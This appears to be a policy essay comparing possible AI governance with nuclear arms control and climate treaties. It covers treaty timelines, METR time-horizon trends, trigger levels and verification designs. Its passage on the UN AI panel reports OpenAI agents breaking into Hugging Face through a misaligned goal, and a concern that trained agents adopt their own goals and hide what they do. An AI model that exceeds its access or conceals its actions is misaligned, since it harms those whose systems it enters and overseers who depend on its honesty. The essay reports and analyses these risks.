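IPCC chair Jim Skea suspended the Addis Ababa meeting with neither a timetable nor a budget. On 4 December governments agreed on a budget for 2027 but put off the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Skea had said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments decided by the end of 2026. If member governments controlled an AI panel's timetable, any of them would have the same chance to delay an unwelcome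 report.

### How long the treaties took

In the table, arms talks begin with the first formal round and climate talks with the decision to negotiate.

| Agreement | Talks begin | Text agreed | In force | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2.9 years |
| START I | June 1982 | July 1991 | December 1994 | 12.4 years |
| New START | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 1.7 years |
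| Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 | December 1997 | February 2005 | 9.9 years |
| Paris Agreement | December 2011 | December 2015 | November 2016 | 4.9 years |

New START was quick because its negotiators could adapt the definitions and inspection methods of START I. A first AI treaty would have no such predecessor, so SALT I is a better guide to how quickly one could be negotiated. Its negotiators avoided the slowest part of the work by relying on satellites instead of inspectors. Even so, weapons technology advanced during the talks, and the United States deployed its first missiles with multiple warheads about seven months in.

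Many of the longer delays were political. The Soviet Union walked out of the START talks in 1983 and stayed away for more than a year. It collapsed five months after signing the resulting treaty, leaving nuclear weapons in four countries. Kyoto could not take effect until countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions had ratified it. After the United States pulled out in 2001, that threshold could not be met until Russia ratified.

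Governments can move much faster when they want to. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in less than two weeks to stop nuclear tests above ground, and the treaty was in force by October. But they had been discussing a test ban since 1958. An AI treaty might follow a crisis just as quickly if diplomats and engineers had done most of the work beforehand.

### What the time horizon measures

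METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of how fast AI is improving. AI agents attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long skilled people take to do the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

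*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ time horizon)ˢ)*

The exponent *s* determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *s* is 1, a model with a four-hour horizon has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour one. Task length is measured by how long a person would take, and AI agents usually finish much faster.

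In March 2025, METR's original paper put the best models' time horizon at around 50 minutes, with a doubling time of about seven months. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would grow about tenfold in a year and about fiftyfold in the time New START took. Over a seven-year IPCC cycle, it would double 23 times and grow by a factor of about ten million. A horizon that started at 27 hours would then cover tasks that would take one person more than 140,000 years of full-time work.

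Nobody could time a person on such a task, or say what the task would be. According to METR (2026), its set of about 230 tasks contained none longer than 30 hours in March. One of the original paper's main authors, also writing for METR (2026), calls it "fraught" to speculate even about horizons of months or years. Most projects of that length involve working with other people, which the tests leave out.

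Small errors in the rate also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. An error of that size matters little over one year, but over seven years a doubling time 10 per cent longer would cut the projected time horizon by more than three-quarters. With the original seven-month doubling time, the horizon would grow about 4,000-fold over those seven years instead of ten-million-fold.

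The rate could also change in either direction. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis, put growth at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027 as one source of rapid gains ran out. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), however, summarises a METR assessment that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. A seven-year extrapolation is therefore useless as a forecast, but it does show a mismatch at any of these rates, since even the slowest would put twelve doublings between one IPCC report and the next.

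The time horizon measures the speed of progress better than the level a model has reached. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 per cent interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. Horizons for tasks that involve looking at a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to five hours.

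AI may be improving more slowly at work that is hard to grade. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, although the newest models came closer than those of a year before. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at 80 per cent reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer than those in OpenAI's and Google's data on real work inside the companies. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If progress on such work is slower, governments have more time than the 3.6-month figure suggests, at least for risks that depend on long, messy projects. They may not have more time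 for hacking, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

### Faster assessment and what it gives up

The UN's AI panel can issue short briefs between its yearly reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, a little over two months after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents. That is very fast compared with the IPCC, which delivered its special report on 1.5°C in October 2018, nearly three years after governments requested it. But at METR's current rate, the time horizon would have grown by about half between the disclosure and the brief.

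The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI attributes the incident to a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. In its brief, the panel distinguishes what happened from what more capable agents might do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about one as evidence that agents will stay controllable.

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that the panel's briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports. The lighter scrutiny matters little for the sequence of events, which METR and OpenAI had already documented, but more for the panel's most serious concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. Much of the evidence for that concern came from OpenAI, and outside reviewers could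 have tested how well it supports a claim about the whole industry.

The International AI Safety Report also published two shorter updates between its full editions of January 2025 and February 2026, one on capabilities and one on safeguards.

Since 2023, a group of climate scientists outside the IPCC has updated the main climate indicators every year, including emissions and human-caused warming, without waiting for the panel's next assessment. The group uses methods close to those in the panel's last report, and governments don't have to approve its figures. Something similar might work for AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic supplies its own figures for now, but plans to let outside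 evaluators monitor them.

Faster publication also gives governments less time to comment on drafts and raise objections. Countries with few AI specialists will find it hardest to respond to a new document every few months. Quick briefs therefore suit incidents and new measurements. Findings that governments might use to justify a treaty should get a slower review, but one that still takes months rather than years.

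AI could help authors review research faster, but it would not have ended the IPCC's dispute over dates. Authors were already drafting the reports while governments argued.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

Negotiators can save time by agreeing in advance what will happen when a measurement reaches a certain level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a voluntary version of this in November. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the proposal, under which each company would adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to carry out tasks. The company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

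Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied by publishing the company's loss figures. He wants shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. For example, a developer might stay within the limit and use later training to make its model more capable.

A trigger also has to leave enough time to respond:

*trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2ⁿ, where n = response time ÷ doubling time*

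Suppose governments believed a time horizon of 1,000 hours was dangerous. If they needed a year to put safeguards in place, they would have to act at about 100 hours. If they needed only three months, they could wait until about 560 hours. Nobody knows where the dangerous level is, and the time horizon may be the wrong thing to measure. But governments that prepared inspectors and legal powers beforehand could let developers go considerably further before restricting them. If progress later became twice as fast, a trigger designed to give a year's warning would give only six months.

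An agreement therefore needs a way to revise its technical rules. New START had a commission that could change the treaty's protocol without a formal amendment, as long as the changes did not affect substantive rights or obligations. Members of the ozone treaty can tighten existing controls without a new round of ratification. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission change the compute threshold unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, normally within three months.

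Letting a commission change a treaty's limits weakens democratic control, because a parliament that approved one limit may find its country bound by another. Legislators would be more likely to accept this power if the treaty restricted how far and how often the commission could move a limit. A commission also needs its members to attend. Russia postponed a meeting of the New START commission in November 2022, a day before it was due to start, and the meeting never took place.

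### Slowing AI development

Governments could instead try to slow AI to a pace their institutions can handle. Progress would have to fall to about 30 per cent of its current rate for the time horizon to double only once between yearly reports, and to about 4 per cent, close to a halt, for it to double only once in a seven-year IPCC cycle. A moderate slowdown could therefore make yearly assessment adequate, but the IPCC's timetable would still be too slow. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days between models would be a modest step in this direction.

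A slowdown would also postpone useful products and research, and governments would have to negotiate an international one. If the negotiations took as long as those for New START, the horizon could grow fiftyfold before the slowdown began. One country or company can act sooner, as OpenAI did when it stopped its most advanced training in September, but its rivals remain free to continue. Governments therefore need faster institutions whether or not they want to slow AI down.

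## What nuclear arms control and the climate regime achieved

The world has about 83 per cent fewer nuclear warheads than at the peak in 1986, while its annual greenhouse gas emissions have grown by at least half since 1990. These figures alone don't show that arms control is the better model for AI, because governments might have scrapped most of those warheads without any treaty, and emissions might have grown faster without the climate agreements.

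| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear warheads | 70,300 (1986) | 12,187 (January 2026) |
| Warheads available for use | about 9,615 (January 2025) | 9,745 (January 2026) |
| Nuclear-armed states | 5 or 6 (1968) | 9 |
| Yearly growth in emissions | 1.7% (1990–2015) | 0.8% (since 2016) |
| Projected warming this century | 3–3.5°C (before Paris) | 2.6–2.8°C (2026) |

### Warheads and nuclear-armed states

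The warhead totals are estimates by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which they have since updated. Russia has about 5,420 warheads and the United States 5,042, together about 86 per cent of the world total. China is third with 620. Most of the decline in warheads happened in the 1990s, though officials often credit it to current or recent agreements.

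The total number of nuclear warheads is falling only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling ones they retired earlier. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, although part of that increase came from a reassessment of Russia's arsenal. It was the ninth yearly rise in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) expects the total to start growing again in the coming years (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026).

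The regime did better at limiting the number of nuclear-armed states. In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said that a president in the 1970s might face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had nuclear weapons. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining the treaty, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory. Kennedy gave his figure as a warning while arguing for a test ban, though, so it is a poor measure of what would have happened without a treaty.

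### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026 and has no successor. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its central limits for another year, but Donald Trump rejected the offer, according to Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026). Trump's secretary of state called for a new era of arms control that would include China.

For a few days in February, it looked as if an informal arrangement might replace the treaty. In their podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026), Lewis and Stein discussed a report that American and Russian envoys had agreed to respect the old limits for six months while they talked. Lewis pointed out that such a deal would have no verification and no agreed definitions, so each side could decide which weapons counted. By the spring, the Arms Control Association's *The NPT Review Conference Must Address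 the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) reported that neither a binding treaty nor a mutual understanding was in force. It cited estimates that each country could add hundreds of warheads to its existing missiles and bombers.

An earlier gap began in 1977, when SALT I's missile freeze expired. The United States never ratified the treaty meant to follow it, but the two sides largely kept to that treaty's limits until 1986. The expiry of a limit therefore need not lead to an immediate build-up. However, a treaty limiting missile defences was still in force then, and the two sides spent much of the time negotiating.

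No such negotiations are under way now. At the end of September the Kremlin said that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point declaration. Its fourth point, in the version published as Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. The wording about nuclear war comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev (Croucher, 2026, *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*).

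The promise of dialogue adds little because the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises have held regular discussions since 2010. In 2022 they made a stronger statement that named a world without nuclear weapons as the ultimate goal. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the three leaders set no timetable and that Putin said nobody would be forced to comply.

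China has long refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on cuts because its arsenal is so much smaller. The equal ceilings that worked at Vladivostok would be hard to apply to all three countries. A ceiling at the American or Russian level would let China build thousands more warheads, and one at China's level would require the other two to give up more than four-fifths of their usable weapons.

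The NPT remains in force, but its members are finding it harder to agree. Their 2026 review conference ended on 22 May without a final document, the third in a row to do so, although the treaty's obligations do not depend on these documents. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) gives a dispute over Iran as an important reason. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran objected to that sentence and to the removal of criticism of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers disagreed about much else but worked together to delete specific disarmament commitments from the draft. This damaged the bargain between nuclear and non-nuclear states more than the lack of a final document did.

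### Emissions and projected warming

Global emissions in 2025 were equivalent to 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, about the same as in 2024, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report. Growth slowed from 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8 per cent a year after that, but it is too early to know whether emissions have peaked. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of the report's summary.

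UNEP now considers warming above 1.5°C unavoidable. Even in the most favourable scenario it still thinks possible, warming would probably peak at 1.7 to 1.8°C and then decline, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require emissions to fall by 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035. If countries kept all their new pledges, emissions would fall by 11 to 15 per cent.

Projected warming has nevertheless fallen since governments adopted the Paris Agreement. The projection for this century was then 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) gives UNEP's current figures as 2.6°C if countries meet their pledges and 2.8°C under existing policies.

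Most of that improvement happened several years ago. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), an independent assessment published in November, puts warming under existing policies at 2.7°C, slightly higher than its estimate for 2021 to 2024. It concludes that collective action has stalled for five years. A year ago UNEP's figure for the pledges was lower, at 2.3 to 2.5°C, according to PBL's *UNEP Emissions Gap report 2025* (2025). Small changes in these figures can be misleading, since changes in method accounted for 0.1°C of the improvement UNEP reported that year.

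The climate regime is also losing the United States, which left the Paris Agreement for the second time in January 2026, will leave the climate convention in February 2027 and has announced its withdrawal from the IPCC. Russia and the United States were the only signatories of the nuclear treaty they let lapse, whereas the climate convention will continue with nearly every other country in it, though without one of the two largest emitters.

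### The missing comparison

None of these figures measures what the treaties caused. That would require a second number:

*effect of a treaty = outcome with the treaty − outcome without it*

Nobody can observe what would have happened without a treaty (the counterfactual), and comparing the world before and after an agreement is a poor substitute because arsenals can also shrink for other reasons. No treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia has ever capped their total stockpiles or required them to dismantle a warhead. The American stockpile still fell from 31,255 warheads in 1967 to 22,217 in 1989 as the armed forces retired older weapons. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons through matching public announcements rather than a treaty.

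Much of the 83 per cent decline was therefore not required by the treaties. The end of the Cold War is the more obvious cause, since both sides suddenly had far less use for the weapons. The treaties may still have helped, because inspections and data exchanges let each government see that the other's deployed forces were shrinking, which probably made it easier to cut its own. But this effect is hard to separate from the political change that made the treaties possible.

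Comparing members of a treaty with non-members raises a different problem, because states choose whether to join. Suppose 80 of 100 states have no interest in a nuclear bomb and all sign a treaty against it. The other 20 are tempted, and ten of them sign. Suppose too that the treaty changes nobody's behaviour, and that three in ten of the tempted states start a weapons programme whether or not they have signed.

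Three of the 90 members (about 3 per cent) will then start one, compared with three of the ten non-members (30 per cent). The treaty appears to have cut the risk by nearly nine-tenths, although it had no effect. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom raised this problem about compliance, and it affects every study of whether treaties work.

### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to remove this bias in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Because they could not observe how much a government wanted the bomb, they estimated its underlying preferences from the treaties it had joined, using a technique that political scientists developed to place legislators on a scale according to their votes. They then compared states that had ratified the NPT with similar states that had not. In the example above, they would compare the ten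 tempted members with the ten tempted outsiders and correctly find no effect.

Fuhrmann and Lupu found that states that had ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after accounting for their preferences. This is better evidence of the treaty's effect than the number of nuclear-armed states, and it goes against the view that the NPT merely attracted countries that never wanted the bomb.

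The method depends on whether a state's treaty record is a good guide to its nuclear ambitions. A government might join treaties on trade and human rights and still want a bomb because it has a dangerous neighbour. Other causes of restraint can also coincide with ratification. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 while secretly working towards nuclear weapons. Its protector, the United States, was pressing it to stop, and early the next year South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. In a statistical comparison, the effect of pressure from an ally may look like an effect of the treaty, although the treaty did give Washington a standard to hold South Korea to.

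Secrecy could bias the result in the treaty's favour. A member has more reason than an outsider to hide a weapons programme, and any undiscovered programme counts as a success for the treaty. But the nuclear export controls that grew up around the NPT made it harder for non-members as well as members to build a bomb. If the regime restrained both groups, the difference between them understates what it achieved.

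Few countries have tried to build nuclear weapons, so a handful of doubtful cases can greatly affect the study's results. The study gives reason to believe that the NPT reduced proliferation, but it does not support an estimate of how many bombs the treaty prevented.

### What Kyoto did to emissions

Every country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol with a target for 2008 to 2012 complied, though nine did so only by buying allowances and credits abroad. Because Russia and its neighbours could comply without doing anything, economists have looked for better tests of the protocol than compliance.

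Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations*, studied 40 countries from 1995 to 2007. To correct for self-selection, they used membership of the International Criminal Court to predict which countries would take on Kyoto targets. Countries that favour international agreements tend to join both, and membership of the court should not itself affect a country's emissions. Kyoto commitments reduced emissions on a country's own territory by about 7 per cent. They did not reduce its carbon footprint, which also counts the emissions from making the goods it imports. Aichele and Felbermayr concluded that Kyoto had at best no effect on the world's emissions.

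Their statistical device is open to doubt because the court's members include nearly all of Europe, where governments adopted energy and climate policies that they might have wanted even without Kyoto. The data also end just before the targets took effect. Imports from China were growing fast for reasons that had little to do with climate policy, and that trend is hard to remove completely.

Other researchers have used synthetic control. They combine countries without emissions targets into an artificial comparison country whose emissions closely matched a real participant's before Kyoto, then check whether the two diverged afterwards. Christian Almer and Ralph Winkler (2017) found very little evidence that the protocol reduced its main participants' emissions. Nada Maamoun (2019) used a related method, taking particular care to account for the collapse of the Soviet economies, and found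 that participants' emissions were about 7 per cent lower than they would have been without the protocol.

Leakage can distort this kind of comparison. Suppose two similar countries each emit 100 tonnes, and a target causes factories that emit 7 tonnes to move from the first country to the second. The countries now emit 93 and 107 tonnes. The difference suggests that the target saved 14 tonnes, but their total is still 200.

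Even if the higher estimate is right and no emissions shifted abroad, the effect was small. The countries with targets produced roughly a quarter of the world's emissions, so a 7 per cent cut in theirs lowered the global total by less than 2 per cent. Global emissions were then growing by about that much every year.

There is less evidence on the Paris Agreement because almost every country joined at about the same time, leaving few outsiders to compare with. UNEP finds that climate policies have had real effects on emissions, and that solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts. Solar panels became cheap partly because of policy. Germany subsidised solar power from 2000, long before it could compete on price, and Chinese manufacturers expanded to meet the demand. Climate diplomacy probably encouraged some of those subsidies, but energy security and industrial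 policy mattered too, and nobody has a convincing way to measure how much each contributed.

### Treaties in other fields

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, covers treaties in many fields besides weapons and climate. They gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 they considered of higher quality. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime matters and security mostly did not. Enforcement mechanisms were the only treaty design feature that seemed to have the potential to make treaties more effective.

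This fits Barrett's argument about incentives. Trade treaties offer members something valuable that other members can take away from those who cheat, and most environmental treaties do not.

However, the conclusion is broader than the evidence. The 224 studies cover only a small fraction of the world's treaties, and researchers tend to choose famous ones with convenient data. Pooling the studies averages effects on things as different as torture and tariffs. The average for a whole field is also a poor guide to a particular treaty within it, and the average for security would hide Fuhrmann and Lupu's result for the NPT. Failing to find an effect does not prove that there was none, especially when few countries remain outside a treaty to serve as a comparison.

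The finding about enforcement needs caution for the same reason as with the NPT. Governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply, so the treaties with enforcement might have done better than the rest even without those penalties.

### Applying the record to AI

Governments wanted nuclear arms control above all to prevent nuclear war. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but this is weak evidence of how safe the arrangements were. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had a 44 per cent chance of avoiding one for the following 81 years. At 2 per cent a year, it would have had about a 20 per cent chance. A few years without a catastrophe under an AI agreement would be even weaker evidence that the agreement was preventing one.

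The aims also differ. In the large warhead cuts, two governments gave up weapons they no longer wanted, whereas an agreement on superintelligence would have to stop developers from building something they very much wanted. The NPT is a closer precedent because states agreed to forgo a capability before they had it, and there is better evidence that the treaty had an effect. But bomb material takes years to produce, which gives other states time to apply pressure, whereas an AI model can be copied much faster.

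Letting a limit expire, as New START did, would also be more dangerous for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. When the treaty lapsed, both arsenals were still close to the size it had allowed, and adding to them takes time. During a pause on AI, chips and algorithms could keep improving, so developers might advance much faster after the pause than before it. An AI limit with a fixed expiry date would therefore need firmer plans for a successor than New START had.

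Both regimes made most of their progress when restraint required less sacrifice. The superpowers cut their arsenals when they stopped regarding each other as mortal enemies, and many countries cut emissions as clean power became affordable. For AI, the counterpart of cheap solar power would be safety methods that reduce a developer's speed or capability only slightly. Governments can fund research on such methods before they agree on any limits, as Germany paid for solar panels, though the research may not succeed in time.

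An assessment panel could help researchers avoid some of the difficulties they have had in measuring the effects of Kyoto and the NPT. Before an AI agreement took effect, the panel could publish forecasts of how training compute, serious incidents and safety spending would develop without it. Climate scientists can compare today's projections with imperfect ones from before the Paris Agreement, but nuclear historians have little more than Kennedy's guess at how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons.

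## Designs that join a scientific panel to a verification agency

Several proposals for AI would link a scientific panel to a verification agency, so that new evidence of a danger leads to inspections and limits. The IPCC publishes findings on climate change but has no power to check or limit emissions, while IAEA inspectors check compliance with rules that governments wrote decades ago. Governments have already built partial versions of a linked system to protect the ozone layer and to detect nuclear tests.

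### How the ozone treaty used its experts

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers put in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. When they adopted the Protocol, scientists had not yet established what was causing the Antarctic ozone hole, which British researchers had reported in 1985.

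The protocol limits each country's consumption of CFCs, which governments calculate from their own records:

*consumption = production + imports − exports*

The Montreal Protocol gives each chemical it controls a weight based on how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. CFC-113 has a weight of 0.8, so a country that gives up ten tonnes of it counts as cutting eight tonnes of CFC-11. Scientists supplied these weights, which became part of the limit. Because the limit applied to the weighted total, governments could choose which CFCs to cut first. Nobody has a weighting for AI that could put a model's hacking and biology skills on one scale.

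At least every four years, members must review the limits using reports from expert panels. Three panels now cover atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. Many experts on the technology panel have come from companies that made or used the chemicals, and they knew which substitutes worked. These experts had a conflict of interest, but the panel could hardly have done its job without them.

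Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten the limit on a chemical it already covers through an adjustment, which doesn't require a new treaty. If they fail to reach consensus, they can adopt it by a two-thirds majority that includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the others. The adjustment then binds every member, including those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In June 1990 members adopted an adjustment and an amendment on the same day. The adjustment, which ordered a phase-out of CFCs, took effect after about eight months, and the amendment after more than two years.

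Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out until rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay, through a fund, the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

The producers' interests mattered too. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, opposed controls for years but supported an international limit in 1986. In March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. It expected to sell substitutes, which customers had little reason to buy while CFCs remained cheap.

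The Montreal Protocol has no inspectorate like the IAEA's, so its members rely on each other's reports and on measurements of the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues found that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries reported making almost none. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities cracked down.

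The technology panel ran into political trouble when its advice began to affect who could use which chemicals. Rich countries were due to give up methyl bromide, a pesticide used by strawberry and tomato growers, by 2005, except for uses that the protocol's members accepted as critical. One of the panel's committees examined each exemption request. In November 2003 governments could not agree on the exemptions, largely because the United States wanted to keep using more than a third of the amount it used in 1991. They had to hold the protocol's first extraordinary meeting the following March, and there they also ordered a review of how the committee worked.

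AI meets some of the conditions that helped the ozone treaty succeed. There are few leading developers, and their engineers know things that outside experts don't. But a developer that stops training a dangerous model has no substitute to sell, unless customers come to prefer more limited or better-controlled systems. Inspectors also can't detect a secret training run by sampling the air, as they can with banned ozone-depleting chemicals.

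### The experts who designed the test-ban network

In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to work out how countries could share seismic data to detect underground nuclear explosions. The group had no mandate to discuss whether governments should ban tests, so both sides in the Cold War could send scientists without conceding anything.

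The group worked for 20 years and tested its designs. In a 1991 trial, stations around the world sent their readings to four data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington. This proved cumbersome, so the experts used a single centre in their next trial, which began in 1995. By then diplomats were negotiating a comprehensive test ban, and they finished in 1996 after about two and a half years. The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations, which detect seismic waves, sound in the oceans and air, and radioactive material.

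An earlier, much faster attempt had failed. In 1958, experts from both blocs took less than two months to agree on a network of about 180 control posts to detect nuclear tests. Within half a year, American scientists had data from new underground tests suggesting that the network would miss more explosions than the experts had thought, but Soviet officials resisted reopening the design. The 1963 test ban did not cover underground tests.

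The modern network has detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. Its staff in Vienna collect and analyse the data, but each government judges for itself whether an event was a nuclear explosion. The treaty is not in force because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until the treaty takes effect, nobody can order the on-site inspections it provides for. Twenty years of technical work produced a monitoring system that functions well, but this was not enough to get all the required governments to accept the legal obligation.

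An AI version of the expert group could start before governments agree on any limit. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that AI arms control will fail without a means of checking commitments, and proposes that Australia help to provide it. Australia has some experience in this role, having hosted one of the four data centres in 1991. However, seismologists could record explosions in another country without its permission, whereas engineers would need a company's permission to test monitoring devices on real AI training.

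### What the AI proposals would build

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) divides the work among four possible institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would assess the evidence. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, and an AI Safety Project would bring researchers together to work on technical protections.

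The Collaborative does much the same job as the ozone fund, because a country might accept monitoring in return for access. It could also spread dangerous technology, since the most useful general-purpose models may be the most open to misuse. As another incentive, Ho and colleagues suggest that countries refuse to import AI from places the Governance Organization has not certified, much as they can bar airlines from countries with inadequate safety oversight. They doubt that a commission with broad political representation could reach a scientific consensus, and they expect some states to fear that inspectors would pass secrets to rivals. Five of the eleven worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one as a contractor, and such an organisation would oversee both companies.

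Even the assessment might need more than one institution. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) recommended a broad UN report, which governments would help to write over several years to win their support, and a separate annual report by independent scientists to keep up with the most advanced systems. Pouget and colleagues feared that a single body would do both jobs badly.

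Governments instead created two fast reports and no slow one. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report both publish about once a year, and neither needs governments to approve its text. This arrangement has avoided disputes like the one over the IPCC's timetable, but it leaves few governments with a stake in the findings.

Belfield's design is the closest to a complete nuclear regime. An International AI Agency would check that each country regulated its developers properly. A Secure Chips Agreement would then restrict advanced chips to countries the agency had certified. Belfield points out that one to three companies control many steps in making these chips, whereas each product on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The agency would begin by testing models and work up to trial audits of data centres, and the whole process might take decades.

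Offering chips works best with countries that have no other source. China makes some of its own, and the United States already restricts which chips it can buy. The United States tightened those restrictions again just before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). To use chips as an incentive for China, the United States would have to offer to relax these controls.

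OpenAI's plan for a US-led body that includes China would build on existing institutions. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, proposed connecting the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation with other countries' AI safety institutes. He compared the result to the IAEA. However, the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, accept IAEA safeguards only on civilian sites they volunteer. An AI agency with the same rules could not insist on inspections in the United States or China, the two countries where they matter most.

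In July, Sam Altman proposed a forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and give access to AI to countries and companies that followed its rules. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) describes enforcement as the open question. Combining the three tasks is also a problem because, if experts' findings help determine who gets access, every government and company that wants it has a reason to influence those findings.

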